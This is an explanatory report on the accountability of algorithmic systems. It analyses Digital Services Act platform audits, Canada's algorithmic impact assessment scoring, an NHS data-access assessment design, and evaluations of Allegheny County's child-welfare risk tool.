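The auditors were less timid than Terzis and colleagues had feared, at least on the simpler duties. Every platform except Wikipedia received at least one negative opinion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Zornetta found that auditors had identified significant inaccuracies in nearly all the platforms' transparency reports, documents that outsiders had never been able to verify. Still, the companies met more than 85% of the requirements on average, according to Tech Policy Press's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*.

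KPMG (2026) reported "steady improvement" in the second round. Positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Compact, which uses KPMG's figures, concludes that compliance has measurably improved. KPMG conducts some of these audits, so it has an interest in showing that they work. The figures also omit duties on which the auditor gave no opinion, since the positive, commented and negative opinions add up to 100% in each year.

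### The missing opinions

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists 14 provisions on which EY reached no conclusion about Facebook, and six that KPMG skipped for TikTok. The European Commission was investigating the platforms over these duties, and EY reasoned that the Commission might hold evidence EY had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include the big audit firms, had recommended this approach.

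A financial auditor also has to withhold her opinion when she lacks evidence. But EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully, so the only missing evidence was whatever the Commission might have. Holznagel finds no basis in the Act for an auditor to skip a duty on these grounds. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects the audit firms were worried about liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Readers of the audit reports therefore get the least information about the duties the Commission most suspects a platform of breaking.

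Where auditors did give opinions, they often used the platform's own standards. EY's contract with Meta, which owns Facebook, excluded legal interpretation, so EY used the Act's text verbatim as its criteria and added Meta's definitions of the vague words. Facebook defined "timely" handling of complaints, for example, as within 72 hours. The EU's detailed audit rules encourage this by having platforms supply the initial benchmarks, as if a company could write part of its own accounting standards.

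The lack of shared definitions can hide real problems. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this feed on after users chose it. EY's audit did not mention this, and EY had not considered whether the choice needed to last. The lack of shared definitions also makes passing results hard to compare. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found that eight platforms had all passed on their influencer advertising duty, although their auditors understood the duty differently. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compares the first round of audits to financial auditing without standard processes or definitions.

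### What the auditors did with algorithms

In its report on YouTube, EY disclaims any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in the reports on TikTok and LinkedIn, and calls this a "white flag". EY did inspect some of YouTube's code and documentation, and confirmed that the main factors in its recommendations matched the public description. But that is little evidence of whether the recommendations harm anyone.

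*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Act bans advertising based on profiling to users whom a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. EY wrote that it had validated YouTube's sorting of minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or error rate. For Facebook and Instagram, it accepted the ages users had entered.

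KPMG was more candid in its audit of TikTok, saying it could not tell whether the recommendation settings had worked throughout the year, because it did not have evidence on all the changes to the system. TikTok received a negative conclusion, while platforms whose auditors described no such difficulty passed. This rewards auditors for keeping quiet about weak evidence. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential versions may explain more.

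They propose that auditors also use fake accounts, for example to compare the adverts that simulated teenagers and adults receive. This would add a black-box test to the inspection, as the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended in 2021. It would also reduce auditors' reliance on what platforms tell them. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok explained 34% of its recommendations to some accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented.

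### X changes its auditor

FTI Consulting took a tougher approach to X. It gave opinions on duties under investigation, and was the only first-round auditor to issue negative opinions on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system and advertising affected these risks. X also claimed to have separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but never produced the assessment. But FTI passed X on giving researchers access to public data, although the Commission had already accused X of breaking that rule.

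X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation. For the second round it hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, and BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Albert reasonably asks whether platforms can now replace any auditor they find inconvenient, although the Act allows them to change auditors and X may have had other reasons for doing so. He also notes that the UK regulator had just fined BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence in a case unrelated to X.

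The change also shows why KPMG's figures are hard to interpret. When a platform replaces an auditor who gives negative opinions with one who gives none, the share of negative opinions falls even if the platform has changed nothing else.

There are some signs of progress on criteria. In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and most companies measured themselves against them in their 2026 reports, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Pornhub argued that site-wide age checks would threaten adults' privacy and push users to less safe sites. FTI, its auditor, rejected this argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub still refused to introduce the checks, and only the Commission can impose a fine.

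The audits required by Article 37 will soon cover a chatbot as well, because the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

### Who should audit, and when

Licensing auditors is one possible remedy. The Ada Lovelace Institute examined it in *Going pro?* (July 2025), based on 15 interviews. It found no agreed scope for AI assurance, which makes it hard to decide what a licensed assessor should know. It also saw limits to certification. A certificate may show that an auditor is competent, but it does not make a company share data with the auditor or stop the company from hiring someone else next year.

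The UK government's roadmap of September 2025 plans a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need, as groundwork for certifying or registering them later. It also includes an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. These measures may improve training, but companies would still choose and pay their assessors. A regulator could instead appoint the auditor, as Ofcom can for its skilled person's reports, and recover the cost from the company.

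*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes giving outside auditors deep access to confidential information so they can verify the safety and security claims of companies developing the most advanced AI models. It describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks designed to detect deception by the developer. With these levels, readers would at least know how much an audit could have found. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) uses the US Food and Drug Administration as a model, which makes companies prove that new drugs and high-risk medical devices are safe and effective before they can sell them. That puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas a DSA audit begins once a service has millions of users. But a drug trial tests a specific treatment on specific patients, and a general-purpose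 AI model has far too many uses to test them all this way.

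## Do impact assessments change systems or show what they did?

An algorithmic risk assessment is much less demanding than a drug trial, and the people who carry it out usually want the system to go ahead. Canada's federal government has required these assessments since 2020. They have given outsiders useful information, but there is little evidence that they have changed the systems. Studies done after a system launches can measure its effects directly, but few systems have had a good one.

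### What gives an assessment force

The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to describe a major project's environmental effects, and the alternatives to it, before approving it. Opponents can sue, and a court can halt a project until the agency assesses it properly. But the agency does not have to choose the least harmful option. The Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley* (1989) that the act prohibits uninformed rather than unwise decisions. Under EU law, developers of the projects covered cannot build without a permit, and the authority that decides whether to grant it must take the assessment and the public's comments into account.

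Data protection law requires a weaker form of impact assessment. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must assess any use of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. It must show why the use is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. If a high risk remains, it must consult the regulator, which can forbid the use. But it need not publish the assessment, and it must seek the views of the people affected only "where appropriate". Even so, in 2020 the Court of Appeal in London found South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition unlawful, partly because the force's data protection assessment was deficient.

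An assessment is therefore hardest to ignore when the law requires it, outsiders can read and comment on it, and someone else's decision depends on it. Canada's version has some of these features.

### How Canada scores a system

Canada's directive covers federal systems that make or support decisions affecting people's rights, privileges or interests, such as visa and benefit decisions. The department responsible fills in an online questionnaire when design begins and again before launch, and publishes the second version. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's official guidance, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, explains the scoring. The 65 questions on risk carry up to 169 points, including up to 52 for impact on people and the environment and up to 55 for data. Another 41 questions, on consultation and safeguards, carry up to 77 points.

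The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, cited here as it stood in 2023, sets the main duties at each level.

| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little impact | 0–25% | None | System may decide alone | None |
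| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | System may decide alone | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human must decide | The department's top official |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human must decide | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

From Level II upwards, the department must also tell people that it uses an automated system. No score leads to an automatic ban.

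Suppose a benefits system scores 90 of 169 possible risk points. That is 53%, which puts it in Level III, where an official must make the final decision. If the department also earns at least 80% of the points for consultation and safeguards (62 of 77), it may take 15% off the risk score. The score then falls to 76.5, or 45%, which puts the system in Level II, where it may decide cases alone.

The deduction gives departments a reason to add safeguards, but it can leave the public without a more important one. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points, so a department can earn the deduction without consulting anyone. The guidance also tells departments to pick the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so a department that cannot answer a risk question gives the system the lowest risk score for it.

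### What Canada's assessments have shown

Departments hardly used the questionnaire at first. An early Research Money article, *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, reported only one assessment, the Treasury Board's own. The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust* later counted two.

By April 2024 there were 18 impact assessments under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* compared this with 303 automated tools, nearly all federal, that the researcher Joanna Redden had found through news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests. The government replied that many of these tools had no direct impact on individuals or businesses. That is fair, since Redden's list included software for spotting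 marine mammals in satellite images. But the directive also has large gaps. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes the tax agency, the armed forces, national security systems, and anything built or bought before April 2020 that has not changed significantly since.

Nobody outside government can calculate how many departments comply with the directive, because nobody has a list of the systems it covers. New York's hiring law has the same problem. Canada's federal AI register, published in November 2025, might have helped. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the register's 409 entries from 42 institutions and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. It warned that such a register can become a "performative compliance exercise". In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law scholar Teresa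 Scassa suggested that each entry should link to the system's impact assessment. She noted that these assessments are meant to be published, "and some are".

The Canadian government has revised the rules several times. In 2023, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), it extended them to internal services and required departments to publish the assessment and the expert review before launch. For the next revision, its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrule the system, and use these records to correct problems. This would add some evaluation after launch to an assessment that is mainly a forecast.

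In *AI Governance on the Ground*, Kaye (2024) interviewed two officials from the team that runs the process. They said IT departments had often done the early assessments alone, and that the assessments improved when lawyers and subject specialists joined in. Their account is plausible, but they have an interest in the scheme's success, and better assessments do not necessarily lead to better systems.

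So far, the assessments have most clearly helped people outside government. The immigration lawyer William Tao told Kaye that the assessment of a youth work-permit tool came with an unusually detailed analysis of the tool's effects by gender and age. Lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool sorted applicants. Earlier requests for such documents had mostly failed.

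### The visa assessment

The most detailed case study, *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), examines software that sorts temporary visa applications by complexity. The software finds some applicants eligible automatically, while officers make every refusal. The study compares the immigration department's assessment of the software with an expert review and with applicants' posts on Reddit. The department rated the system Level II. It rated the effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software automates only positive decisions.

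This reasoning leaves out an obvious possible harm to other applicants, who may wait longer or face closer checks if the system speeds some through. The assessment gives little detail about which facts determine an applicant's group. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long answer, and many of the supporting documents are not public.

On Reddit, visa applicants described how delays and refusals had disrupted their jobs and family plans. One was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth. The posts are about the visa process as a whole, so they cannot show that the sorting software caused any delay.

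The expert review, by the government's National Research Council, was more informative. The council identified the model as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits, and praised its transparency, but recommended trying more complex models as well. The department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. That was probably a good choice, but it means the review's main suggestion about the design did not change the system.

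Departments complete the questionnaire twice but only have to publish the final version. With both versions, a researcher could easily run a better test of the assessments by comparing the answers and asking what changed and why.

### Making access depend on the assessment

In *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), the Ada Lovelace Institute designed a process that could affect whether a project got the data it needed. It was for companies and researchers who wanted to use a planned national collection of NHS medical images, for example to train software that detects tumours. Applicants would first assess their own project, including who it might harm and how. They would then discuss it at a workshop with patients and members of the public, and revise the assessment. A data access committee would read the revised assessment before deciding whether to release the images, and the NHS would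 publish it.

This fixes two weaknesses of the Canadian version. Patients can raise harms that the developers have missed, and the developers have a strong reason to take those harms seriously because they need the data. The NHS announced a trial in February 2022, but the institute's report describes a design and contains no results. The method would also be hard to copy where a developer already has the data it needs.

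### Paperwork and forethought

Canada's approach and the NHS design are unusually open. *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, examined more than 40 policies from over 20 national and local governments. It found that, in practice, most algorithmic impact assessments were self-assessments that did not substantively involve the affected communities, and many were not public.

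In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst argued that only developers know enough about their systems to assess them, so any law requiring assessments must leave developers some discretion. He expected companies that want to make money and avoid lawsuits to use that discretion to weaken the requirement and treat it as paperwork.

Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2021) argue in *Assembling Accountability* that an "impact" is whatever the assessor decides to count, which may differ from the harm people suffer. They therefore want affected communities to help define the impacts. The visa case supports their argument, because the assessment paid little attention to waiting, which mattered a great deal to applicants.

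Selbst nonetheless favours assessments. He sees two aims for them: to make developers consider harm early, and to create records from which regulators can learn. The second aim can succeed even if companies comply only partly, and he hopes that habits will improve over time. Canada's experience fits the second aim better than the first, since lawyers have made good use of the records. Considering harm early may well have prevented some bad designs, but there is rarely a public record of abandoned plans.

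The EU plans to apply the idea more widely. Article 27 of its AI Act requires certain organisations to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. These are public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. They must set out who could be harmed, how staff will oversee the system and what they will do if harm occurs. They must then notify a regulator, but do not need its approval. The duty was due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed it to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

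### What would have happened without the system

Evaluating what a system did after launch is difficult in a different way, because a researcher must estimate what would have happened without it, which economists call the counterfactual.

Suppose a county investigates 50% of reports of child abuse in one year, 46% in the next and 42% in the third. It then introduces a risk score, and the rate stays at 42%. A simple before-and-after comparison shows no effect. But if the rate would otherwise have fallen to 38%, the score raised it by four percentage points. Researchers can allow for this by projecting the earlier trend, though the trend might have ended even without the score.

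She can also use a neighbouring county that did not introduce a score:

effect = (change in the county with the score) − (change in the county without it)

If the neighbour's rate fell from 42% to 38% in the same year, the estimate is 0 − (−4), which is again four points. This works only if the two counties would otherwise have changed in the same way.

A randomised trial avoids that assumption. The county shows staff the score for some reports, chosen at random, and withholds it for the rest. With enough reports, the two groups should be alike in everything else, so a difference in outcomes is probably due to the score. One problem with trials is that staff who see scores for some families may start to judge the others differently.

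### The Allegheny County evaluation

In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child-welfare hotline staff a risk score for the children in each report. The score draws on public records and estimates the chance of serious later involvement with the child-welfare system, such as removal from home. Staff use it with the caller's account to decide whether to investigate.

Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University evaluated the tool for the county in 2019 by comparing reports from before and after its introduction. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county then took further action or soon received another report about the child, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if no new report soon followed.

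According to the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's summary of the findings, decisions to investigate became moderately more accurate, while decisions not to investigate became slightly less accurate. The number of investigations, which had been falling, stopped falling. If the decline would otherwise have continued, the tool added to the county's workload. Staff members were not noticeably more consistent with one another than before.

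The effects did not differ much or consistently between racial groups. This is only partly reassuring, because a tool that affects Black and white families equally leaves any existing gap between them in place. The accuracy measures also depend largely on what callers and the county did next, rather than on whether a child was safe. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince themselves called for more work on safety and wellbeing.

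Critics worried that the evaluation gave the tool legitimacy and encouraged other places to score families. The evaluation compared screening with and without the tool, but did not address whether a county should score families at all. Virginia Eubanks had objected in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that the county's data come largely from public services. A family that pays for private therapy leaves fewer records than one that relies on public care, so the tool has more data on poor families. Comparing screening accuracy would not settle that objection. But without an evaluation, the county would have had even less reason to question the tool.

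### Later studies and a randomised trial

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysed four years of decisions in Allegheny County. If staff had simply followed the algorithm's score, the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20%. The actual gap was 9%, because staff often disagreed with the tool. In 2022, soon after the Associated Press reported these findings, Oregon decided to stop using a similar tool it had built.

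This result looks worse for the tool than the Stanford evaluation did, but both can be true. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, who did the Stanford evaluation, compared staff who had the tool with staff who did not, while Cheng and colleagues compared staff who had the tool with the tool alone. Together, the results suggest that the county should be wary of pressing its staff to follow the score.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found further support for this in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. A technical fault had made the county's software display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow these than the correct ones, even though nobody had told them about the fault.

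In *The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection* (2022), Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills describe their randomised trial of a similar tool elsewhere in the United States. Fewer children went to hospital with injuries when staff could see the score. Injuries are a much more direct measure of whether children are protected than the outcomes in the Stanford evaluation, and random assignment makes it far more likely that the tool caused the difference. Staff did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores, and Grimon and Mills suggest that having the score let staff concentrate on other details of the report.

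This is the best evidence that such a tool can help children, but it comes from one trial. The result may not hold in a county with a different tool, or where managers expect staff to follow the score. The result also does not resolve Eubanks's objection, since a tool can prevent injuries and still lead to closer monitoring of poor families than rich ones.

### Findings that bind nobody

An impact assessment may change nothing, even if its findings are convincing. The United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights, adopted in 2011, ask companies to identify the harm they do, consult the people affected and act on what they learn. A human rights impact assessment is the usual way to do this. But the principles are not binding law, so they do not legally require a company to act on the findings.

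Facebook, for example, commissioned an assessment on Myanmar, where people had used its platform to incite violence against the Rohingya minority. It published the assessment in November 2018 and admitted that it had not done enough. The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK said that Facebook then acted against the recommendations. They cited a February 2019 Guardian article about the company's new approach in Myanmar, which included a ban on four ethnic armed groups and baffled local activists. Because the assessment was public, the activists could compare Facebook's actions with the recommendations, but they could not make the company follow them.
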